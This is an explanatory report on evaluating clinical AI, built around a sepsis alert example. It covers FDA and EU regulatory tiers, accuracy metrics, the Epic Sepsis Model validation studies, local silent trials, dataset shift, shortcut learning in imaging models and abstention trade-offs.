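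Patients in a district without a specialist may gain from a tool that arrives two years early, but those who use it in those two years face the uncertainty that the company no longer has to resolve. Neither a business federation nor an association of hospitals represents patients directly. Their strongest claim is probably to be told when a device has reached them on thinner evidence.

The argument over the FDA's legal powers predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that after an advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed said the FDA already had sufficient powers, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways. Formal policy may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that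 the key guidance followed years after that.

### One line in European law

The EU's AI Act grades medical AI much more coarsely. Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A sepsis program would therefore be high-risk whether it displayed a score or ordered a drug, and its maker would have to meet the same requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

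Those duties have not yet taken effect for medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. So as of December 2026, a company selling a sepsis alert in Europe must follow the medical-device rules, which already require risk management and, for most such software, the outside assessment.

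A single dividing line is simple to administer, and vendors gain nothing by disguising an instruction as information. But the Act alone gives no guidance on how much more evidence a program needs when it starts taking action.

### Three versions of the sepsis alert

Suppose the vendor sells three equally accurate versions of the program. The first shows a score on the nurse's screen, the second pages the hospital's emergency team, and the third orders antibiotics itself. Each version finds 192 of the year's 240 cases and raises 576 false alarms, three for every true one.

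When the alert appears on the nurse's screen, each false alarm leads to an examination. At five minutes each, these take 48 hours of nursing time a year, which most hospitals would accept. The pager version calls the emergency team to a patient who doesn't need it about 11 times a week, and each time the team is unavailable to somebody who might. The ordering version gives 576 people a year antibiotics for an infection they may not have. If one in a hundred reacts seriously, it injures about six patients a year, twice the number seriously harmed by missed alerts in the earlier estimate, which makes false alarms the main danger.

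The two grids treat the versions differently, and neither settles every case.

| Version | Regulators' matrix | Independence on the FDA's grid | Main evidence to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a score | III, or II on a generous reading | Information without direction | Test on past records; check that nurses understand the score |
| Pages the team | III, arguably IV | Directs an action | Shadow deployment; clinicians' review of the pages; a monitored trial period |
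| Orders antibiotics | IV | Acts, with or without supervision | Prospective study of patient outcomes; tests of every order it can place |

The sepsis score fits better in category III than in category II, because the matrix counts spotting early signs of a disease as driving care. A vendor would prefer category II, on the grounds that the score only informs care. Category III also contains the pager, though a strict reviewer might move the pager up to IV because the team acts at once. The FDA's grid separates the two more clearly, but its example of undirected information is the risk of a future heart attack or similar event, while a sepsis score estimates risk tonight. A wrong sepsis score has graver consequences, even though the software is no more independent.

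The FDA's device classes are another risk scale. In 2024 the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore as a Class II, or moderate-risk, device. The program, made by Prenosis, helps clinicians predict and diagnose sepsis. Nobody has said where Class II ends on the new grid.

The agency doesn't specify a test for each region, so the last column of the table is a judgement, though the reasons for it are fairly strong. Old records can show how often the score is right, but not how 11 needless calls a week affect an emergency team. The pager therefore has to run silently on live patients first, while someone counts the pages it would have sent. Clinicians then review a sample to judge which calls were worth making. A monitored trial period follows, because a team that learns to distrust the pager will start to arrive late.

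The ordering version must meet all of those requirements and also show that patients do better. This requires a study that follows treated patients, ideally a randomised trial, because a silent run can't show whether earlier antibiotics save more people than the extra prescriptions injure. Testers would also have to check, as they wouldn't for the other versions, that the program orders the right drug and dose for the right patient, accounts for recorded allergies, and doesn't place a second order because the first was slow to appear. Requiring a doctor's signature before the nurse gives the drug would move the program from autonomous to supervised action. The hospital should then measure how often doctors refuse to sign when they should.

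### From principles to yes-or-no questions

A hospital that buys an AI alert may never see the developer's risk file. The Coalition for Health AI wrote its Responsible AI Guide for both developers and hospitals. The guide breaks five principles (usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and security with privacy) into considerations tied to stages in a system's life, from defining the problem to monitoring after deployment. Accompanying checklists turn these considerations into yes-or-no questions for a reviewer.

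For the sepsis alert, the safety principle might lead to the consideration that the team should understand how errors could hurt patients, and then to the question of whether the team has identified the risks to patients and planned how to reduce them. Two competent reviewers could both read this question correctly and still easily disagree, because it doesn't specify how complete the list of risks must be or whether a poor plan counts. One might tick yes because a document headed "Risks" has a plan beside each entry, while the other ticks no because the document omits alerts sent to an empty workstation at night.

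A hospital can measure how far its reviewers agree by having two of them complete the checklist separately. The raw percentage can mislead, however, because some agreement occurs by chance. If each reviewer answers yes to 90 of 100 questions and their answers are unrelated, they will still agree on about 82 (81 shared yeses and one shared no). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is zero despite 82 per cent agreement.

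Narrower questions get more consistent answers. For example, anyone with the log can determine whether at least 95 per cent of last month's test alerts, including those at night, reached a nurse within five minutes. But a system can more easily meet a narrow requirement without being safe, since a nurse may receive an alert and ignore it. A broad question lets an experienced reviewer notice what is missing from the file. A hospital needs both kinds, and it should let a "no" stop the installation only where two reviewers would reach it from the same evidence. For the broad questions, a written reason is more useful than a tick.

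## Reliability targets and testing at the hospital

A hospital can check from a log whether its test alerts reached a nurse within five minutes. Writing a requirement for how often the alerts are right is harder. The program can miss a patient with sepsis or flag a patient without it, and how many errors of each kind the nurses see depends on the patients as well as the software.

### How to measure a sepsis alert

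Suppose the program runs on 10,000 admissions, and 5% of the patients have sepsis. The program flags 400 of the 500 patients with sepsis and 950 of the 9,500 without it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

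- Sensitivity = true alerts ÷ all patients with sepsis = 400 ÷ 500 = 80%
- Specificity = patients rightly left alone ÷ all patients without sepsis = 8,550 ÷ 9,500 = 90%
- Positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 400 ÷ 1,350, or about 30%

Nurses mostly notice the predictive value, because seven alerts in ten send them to a patient who doesn't have sepsis. It depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

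Predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a hospital where only 2% of 10,000 patients have sepsis, the same program flags 160 of the 200 cases and 980 of the other 9,800 patients. The predictive value falls to 160 ÷ 1,140, or about 14%. Nurses now examine about seven flagged patients to find one case, up from three or four.

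Calibration matters when the program shows a risk as a percentage. A program is well calibrated if, among patients given a predicted risk of p, a proportion p have sepsis, or P(sepsis | predicted risk = p) = p. To check this, a tester groups patients with similar predictions. If 200 patients have a predicted risk of about 30%, about 60 of them should have sepsis. If only 30 do, the program is predicting twice the actual risk for that group. It may still rank patients in the right order, so a well-chosen threshold could work, but a doctor who relies on the "30%" on the screen would overestimate the risk.

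Most people ask first for accuracy, the share of all patients whom the program classifies correctly. Here it is (400 + 8,550) ÷ 10,000, or 89.5%. A program that never raised an alert would score 95%, because it would be right about all 9,500 patients without sepsis. A hospital whose contract required 90% accuracy would therefore reject the working program and accept one that never raised an alert.

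Vendors more often quote the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect program has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC covers every threshold, which helps in comparing two models, but a hospital has to choose one threshold and staff its wards for the resulting alerts. All these measures suit programs with a yes-or-no output, while open-ended text needs other tests.

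### What happened with the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 843 of the patients with sepsis and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It also flagged about 6,100 patients without sepsis, so only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. The 843 true alerts overstate the model's usefulness, because only 183 of them concerned patients who had not received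 timely antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained the gap between the two results in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician ordered antibiotics or tests. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition. But doctors want to know about the cases they haven't recognised, so a model that predicts when they will recognise sepsis is of little use to them.

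Epic objected that the study took a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also told reporters that each organisation chooses its own threshold, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. The objection has some force against the 33% and the 12%, because a different threshold would have changed the balance of missed cases and false alerts, but much less against the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on local data could have raised the AUROC, but version 1 had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

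Later studies of version 1 mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a confidence interval entirely below the range Epic had reported. One of the three covered nine hospitals in a network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The 2% calculation above is therefore too simple, because it held sensitivity and specificity constant while prevalence changed. A hospital with more sepsis also has different patients, so all three figures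 can change together.

Another Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024), found that version 1 couldn't distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. The AI companion to ISO 14971 warns about this fault, in which a program scores well by detecting the doctors' suspicion.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that each hospital can retrain on its own records. Andrew Wong also led the first test of it at several health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American systems. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. It fell only slightly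 when the researchers counted just the warnings that came before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate blood test. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, version 2's predictive value was between 13% and 26%, roughly double that of version 1.

That is a real improvement, and it supports part of Epic's reply, since all four systems had first tuned the model to their own patients. However, staff could see the alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines signs of organ damage with suspected infection, and counted those two orders as evidence of suspicion. An alert could therefore lead to orders that helped it count as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't rise after installation, so this effect was probably small. The study also didn't test whether fewer patients died.

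The invented program in this example performs better than version 2 did at two of the four systems, where version 2's specificity was below 90% even at a sensitivity of 60%. Many hospitals use a program worse than the invented one. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### A requirement that a tester can check

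A usable requirement for the sepsis alert might read as follows:

"The program flags adults on this hospital's general wards who meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and it flags them before a clinician orders antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. It uses an alert threshold fixed before testing. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity lies entirely above 75%. A patient the program cannot score counts as missed. It raises at most three false alerts for each true one, counting one alert per patient per stay. The hospital reports the same figures by age, sex and ethnic group."

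The requirement has to specify the threshold because the same score can catch a different share of cases at each hospital. In the 2026 study, the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Without the clause about unscored patients, a sensitivity figure can leave out many missed cases. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because version 2 gives unreliable scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. A vendor can defend the exclusion because the program was never meant to work without a blood count, but the hospital still had to find these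 patients.

Alert burden, the work that alerts create, depends on how the tester counts. Over a whole hospital stay, staff at the four systems would have had to evaluate between four and eight alerts to find one case. When an alert counted as true only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, and each 15-minute score above the threshold counted as a separate alert, the number was between 21 and 35. Staff who expect four alerts per case will soon stop answering them if they get 30. Blocking repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the volume considerably, but most alerts were still false.

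A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high predictive value either. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC of the four, 0.92, but a predictive value of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a higher predictive value, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

The confidence interval shows how far chance could have affected the result. For a sensitivity s measured on n patients with sepsis, the usual approximation is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). With 400 of 500 cases flagged, the interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%, so the program passes. It also passes on false alerts, with 2.4 for each true one. At the hospital with 2% prevalence, the program also flags 80% of cases (160 of 200), but it fails on both counts because the interval starts at 74.5% and there are six false alerts for each true one.

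Small samples cause the most trouble when the hospital tests subgroups. If 50 of the 500 patients with sepsis are under 40 and the program flags 40 of those 50, the confidence interval for the share it flags runs from about 69% to 91%. The hospital can't tell from this whether the program works better or worse for younger patients. It should report that it doesn't know, because "no significant difference by age" would suggest that it had ruled out a difference. Wong and colleagues had thousands of cases and found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

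### How many failure-free cases a claim needs

Some requirements concern rare failures. Suppose the vendor promises that fewer than 1 in 10,000 alerts will fail to reach a nurse, and a tester sends n dummy alerts, all of which arrive. If each alert fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

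(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After n cases without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A hundred successful dummy alerts show only that fewer than 3% fail. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 fail, the tester needs about 30,000 alerts with no failures. If one fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

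Running 30,000 tests is feasible for dummy alerts, because a computer can send them all day, but not for missed diagnoses, because only patients with sepsis count as cases. At 5% prevalence, finding 30,000 cases would take 600,000 admissions, or 60 years at a hospital that admits 10,000 people a year. When a vendor claims a very low rate of missed cases, the first thing to ask is how many cases it tested.

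The formula is reliable only if the test cases are independent. A program that scores each patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day, so about 104 patients staying three days each would supply 30,000 scores. But these scores are not independent, because a program that handles a patient correctly at noon will probably do so again at 12:15. The tester has, in effect, about a hundred cases, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 1 in 10,000.

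Shared causes of failure are worse because a test can miss them entirely. Suppose the paging server goes down for one day a year. A tester who sends 30,000 alerts on any other day will see every one arrive, but over the year about 1 alert in 365 will be lost, nearly 30 times the promised rate. Spreading the test over several months and finding out which parts of the system can fail all at once would both help, but neither would make the result apply to patients or equipment that the test didn't include.

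### Local validation, from old records to a silent trial

Local validation means testing a tool on the data and in the workflow of the hospital that will use it. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, assign this testing to the team that wants to install the tool. A separate governance team, if possible with no members in common, then reviews the results. The separation is sensible because people who have spent a year preparing to install a tool will find it hard to recommend against it.

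Before seeing the data, the team writes down the requirement, including the definition of sepsis and the result that would stop the project. Otherwise, it can nearly always find a threshold or a definition under which the program passes.

Next, the team runs the program on the hospital's old records. If the hospital has retrained the model on its own patients, the test has to use later records, because a model does better on the patients it was trained on. The team also has to reconstruct what the record contained at each moment. A laboratory result stamped with the time of the blood draw may have reached the record two hours later, and a test that supplies it before then gives the program information it wouldn't have had.

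The team then needs to know which patients had sepsis. An automatic rule such as Sepsis-3 can label every record, but it finds only patients whom somebody suspected of having sepsis and treated, so clinicians should also read a sample of charts. The sample must include patients who had no alert, to find missed cases, and it has to be larger than people expect. In the example, 100 of the 8,650 patients without an alert had sepsis, so a reviewer who reads 500 of those charts will find about six cases. With so few cases, the team can estimate only that the alert missed between about 40 and 225 patients, which puts its sensitivity between 64% and 91%. Reading more of the charts with scores just under the threshold would narrow the range, provided the team corrects for oversampling them.

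The team uses these results to choose a threshold with the nurses who will answer the alerts. It then starts a silent trial (called "shadow deployment" in the FDA's discussion paper), in which staff can't see the live scores. The trial can reveal problems that old records can't, such as a ward's monitors sending readings an hour late or the program losing track of patients who change beds. It also shows how many alerts would arrive on a busy night shift, which is hard to judge from an annual average.

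A silent trial also avoids bias in the comparison. Because the score doesn't change anyone's care, an alert can't lead to treatment that prevents an illness and then be counted as a false alarm.

During the trial, the program will sometimes flag a patient whom nobody else is worried about, and no one will act. A hospital can defend this while it doesn't know whether the alerts are any good, since patients get the care they would have had without the program. This is harder to defend once an analyst is watching the scores live. The simplest arrangement is to keep the scores locked for a few weeks, agree in advance when someone will look at them, and end the trial early if the program is clearly finding patients whom staff miss.

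A hospital that already depends on an alert can't simply silence it. This was true of the four systems in the 2026 study, so Wong and colleagues couldn't test both versions silently at once, but they did run version 1 in the background after version 2 replaced it. A hospital could instead run a new version silently beside the old one before switching.

The number of sepsis cases determines how long the trial should last. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 246 cases. With 10,000 admissions a year and 5% prevalence, that takes six months. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would need five years at the same prevalence.

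If the program passes, the hospital turns the alerts on for a few wards first, because a silent trial can't show whether nurses will respond. The checks continue as long as the program is in use.

### Which hospitals test their tools

In the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey, hospitals report what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on data from their own "hospital or health system". Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues reported the results for the US health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). Of the hospitals that used such models in 2024, 82% had tested at least some for accuracy and 74% had tested at least some for bias, such as a higher rate of false alerts for one racial group. The share that had tested most or all of their models was 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from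 63% and 44% a year earlier.

Very few hospitals reported testing none of their models. More answered "don't know", 15% when asked about accuracy and 21% when asked about bias. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the nurses who answer the alerts are unlikely to know either.

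The averages conceal large differences between hospitals. These are the shares that had tested most or all of their models in 2024:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
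| Uses the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals are falling behind hospitals that belong to a health system in testing predictive models for accuracy. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of system members that tested most or all of their models rose from 66% to 76%, while the share of independent hospitals went from 44% to 41%. Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive models at all (37% did in 2024, compared with 86% of system members), so fewer of their patients are exposed to an untested one.

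The true rates may be lower than the survey suggests because only about half of hospitals responded. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the nonrespondents were more often small, rural and independent. Both research teams gave extra weight to responses from hospitals similar to the nonrespondents, but this can't correct for unmeasured differences. Their national figures are almost identical, but they come from the same survey, so the agreement is little evidence that they are accurate.

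The question's wording also favours hospitals in a system, since a test at one member can count for all the others. Version 1 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.72 at some hospitals in a network and 0.54 at another, so a test at one member may be a poor guide to performance at the next. The survey also doesn't cover the quality of the test, so a hospital that ran a proper silent trial and one that looked at 50 charts can both answer yes.

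More recent figures cover use but not testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) reported that in 2025 about 70% of American hospitals used AI to predict risks such as sepsis in inpatients (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

Money and staff probably explain much of the gap, but small hospitals also have too few cases. The hospital with 1,000 admissions can't measure sensitivity on its own in any reasonable time. It would do better to pool its cases with similar hospitals, or to ask the vendor for results from places with the same kind of patients. It can measure specificity by itself, because nearly all its patients don't have sepsis. Three months of silent running would measure specificity to within about four percentage points, and would also show whether the data arrive on time and how many alerts the night nurse would have to answer.

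## Robustness to changed data, unusual inputs and attacks

A silent trial tests a program on one hospital's patients over a few months. The hospital may then use it for years, while its patients, its equipment and the diseases in circulation change. Robustness concerns how much of its measured performance the program keeps through these changes.

### Three ways the data can change

Let x stand for what the sepsis program reads about a patient, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and y for whether the patient has sepsis. The developers fit the program to patients from one joint distribution, P_old(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of signs and outcome. The hospital then uses it on patients from another, P_new(x, y). *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines dataset shift as any difference between the two. A joint distribution can be split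 in two ways, and the main kinds of shift differ in which part changes:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y)

In the first case, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes. Suppose the hospital starts admitting many more people over 80. A patient of a given age with given signs is as likely to have sepsis as before, so P(y | x) stays the same. The program still works if it learned that relationship well for people over 80, but it may do badly if its training records contained few of them.

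In the second case the disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. P(y) changes and P(x | y) doesn't. This affects the predictive value of an alert, and it also makes the displayed percentages wrong. Developers can correct them without retraining the model, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains, by applying Bayes' rule:

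new odds = old odds × (odds of the disease at the new prevalence ÷ odds at the old prevalence)

If the program gives a patient a 30% risk of sepsis at a hospital where 5% of patients have it, the odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. For a hospital where 2% have sepsis, these odds are multiplied by (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.39. The corrected odds are 0.17, which is a risk of 14%. This correction assumes that the hospitals differ only in how common sepsis is, but hospitals with more sepsis often have sicker patients too.

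In the third case, the link between signs and disease changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. No formula can correct for this, because nobody knows in advance how the link has changed, so the developers need new cases with new labels.

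Real changes often combine the three. If the hospital's new analyser reports lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, a normal result of 2 becomes 18. The program now receives numbers it has rarely received before, and each number represents a different lactate concentration than it used to.

### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

A model can also fail at a new hospital because of shortcut learning, which means it relies on a cue that happens to accompany the disease in its training data but has no medical connection to it.

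Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well a pneumonia-detection model performs on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

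The model did no worse on Indiana's X-rays than on those from Mount Sinai alone, where it scored 0.805, or NIH alone, where it scored 0.733. The 0.931 on the pooled set was misleading because pneumonia appeared on 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1% of NIH's, so a model could do well just by identifying where each X-ray came from.

In the data Zech and colleagues used, about 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image will therefore correctly order 73% of random pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without (0.91 × 0.80). Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital, and half of those will be in the right order by chance. That gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and they measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

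They also showed that a network could be trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, helped by details such as the markers that show left and right. Networks could also recognise which department within Mount Sinai an X-ray came from, so training on a single hospital's X-rays doesn't remove the danger.

The best evidence that the pneumonia model exploited such cues comes from an experiment in which the researchers varied how common pneumonia was among the training patients from two hospitals. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one as at the other, the model's score rose at those two hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, and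 the researchers couldn't rule out other differences between the hospitals.

### Whether newer models still do this

Many developers now start from a foundation model, which has learned general features from a very large collection of images, and add a small classifier for each task. In pathology, where models read microscope images of stained tissue, foundation models still pick up features specific to individual hospitals, despite the size and variety of their training data.

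De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types from five centres. A foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and patches with similar lists are "neighbours". For every patch, the researchers looked at the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated a robustness index:

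index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

An index above 1 means that biology influences the model more than the centre does. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier using its features correctly identified the centre 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model's diagnoses don't necessarily depend on the hospital just because its features reveal it. So De Jong and colleagues also looked at patches that a classifier had assigned the wrong cancer type, and at the neighbours responsible for each error. If the hospital made no difference, a fifth of those neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest neighbours did, which indicates that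 the classifier was largely matching patches by hospital.

A larger study by Jonah Kömen and colleagues, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), found robustness deficits in all 20 models it tested. Its benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, but even combining standardised stain colours with corrected features didn't remove the performance drops between centres, as *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports.

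Other repairs look more promising. The 2026 review describes a method that filters hospital information out of the UNI model's features. It cut the AUROC for predicting the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUROC for predicting the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review warns that filtering can discard real medical information, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their scanners.

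Shortcuts can also involve patient traits such as age and sex. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) examined six foundation models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Removing age and sex information from their features made disease predictions worse every time. The removal might also have discarded real signs of disease, since ageing and glaucoma both alter the optic disc. Sharma therefore paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age and, where there were enough pairs, the same sex, so that age and sex no longer helped to predict the disease. On these pairs, removing the information did not measurably worsen predictions. The models had been using age and sex as shortcuts, and such a model could give a false alarm for a healthy older person. One of the glaucoma datasets yielded only 79 pairs, too few to rule out a small biological effect there.

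Sharma also found that after further training on that small dataset, one model's glaucoma score followed age in healthy eyes nearly twice as closely, while its AUROC stayed the same. A hospital that compared only the AUROC before and after an update would have missed this change.

### The tests that frameworks recommend

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus guideline published in the *BMJ*, contains the fullest set of recommendations for healthcare. In eight rounds of drafting, comment and voting, 117 experts from 50 countries produced its 30 recommendations. Testing on outside data or at several sites is "highly recommended" even for research prototypes, and local validation has the same grade once a tool is meant for patients.

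The experts disagreed over whether to ask for testing at many centres or at the local one, but the two kinds of test catch different faults. Developers can use tests at several sites to check whether a model has learned patterns specific to one hospital, while a hospital can use a local test to check whether the tool works there. The pneumonia study suggests that developers running any multi-site test should report each site's results separately, because pooling produced the misleading 0.931, and should include at least one site that contributed no training data.

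Stress tests degrade the inputs on purpose. For images, Lekadir and colleagues suggest adding noise or blur. For the sepsis program, a tester might take 1,000 old records, delete the latest lactate result from each, run the program again and count how many alerts change. This takes little work because the tester doesn't need to know which patients had sepsis. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on testing neural networks, would require testers to try each disturbance separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations (ISO, 2025). Testing combinations is wise for a hospital, where a monitor may break on the same night that the laboratory is slow.

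A program that never raised an alert would pass the lactate test. The tester should therefore also include changes that ought to affect the output, for instance by checking that a lower blood pressure never reduces the score.

Subgroup tests compare results by age, sex, ethnicity and other attributes. Lekadir and colleagues mention the statistical parity difference, which is the gap between the shares of two groups that a program flags. Their example treats a gap of up to 0.1 as fair. This measure suits a sepsis alert badly, because a program that flags 20% of patients over 70 and 8% of younger ones would fail even though sepsis may be more common in the older group. Comparing sensitivity and false alarms in each group is more informative, and Sharma's results are a good reason to look at false alarms among healthy older patients in particular.

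Developers can also add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which compares each new case with the training data and flags those that look too different. For example, it should flag a lactate of 18. But because the detector checks only the inputs, it will miss a change in what they mean, such as when the same X-ray pattern comes to indicate a different disease. Finding that kind of change requires checking the diagnoses.

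### When the program should decline to answer

A program that recognises a doubtful case can abstain, which means it gives no answer and passes the case to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers.

Suppose a program is sure of 80% of its cases and errs on 2% of them, while it errs on 15% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15%, or 4.6%. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, its error rate falls to 2%, and a fifth of all cases go to people. Suppose also that within the 80%, it errs on 1% of the surest three-quarters and on 5% of the others. It could then abstain more often still:

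| Coverage | Error rate on decided cases | Program's errors per 10,000 cases | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6% | 460 | 0 |
| 80% | 2% | 160 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 1% | 60 | 4,000 |

Abstaining reduces errors only where people do better than the program on the cases it refers to them. Referring the first 2,000 cases removes 300 of the program's 460 errors, and referring the next 2,000 removes only 100 more. If clinicians err on 10% of the first 2,000, they add 200 errors, for a total of 360. If they also err on 10% of the next 2,000, the total returns to 460, and staff have handled 4,000 extra cases without reducing errors.

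Like accuracy, an error rate can hide missed cases. If 500 of the 10,000 patients (5%) have sepsis, the 160 remaining errors could all be missed cases, almost a third of the patients with sepsis. So a hospital needs figures for sensitivity and false alarms at each level of coverage, and it should check whether the program abstains more often for some groups of patients.

Abstention depends on the program being uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. Lekadir and colleagues recommend calibrated estimates of uncertainty, but calibration at one hospital may not hold at another. A model that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong about every patient for whom the shortcut fails. Abstention therefore works best together with a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and the hospital needs someone free to take the cases the program declines.

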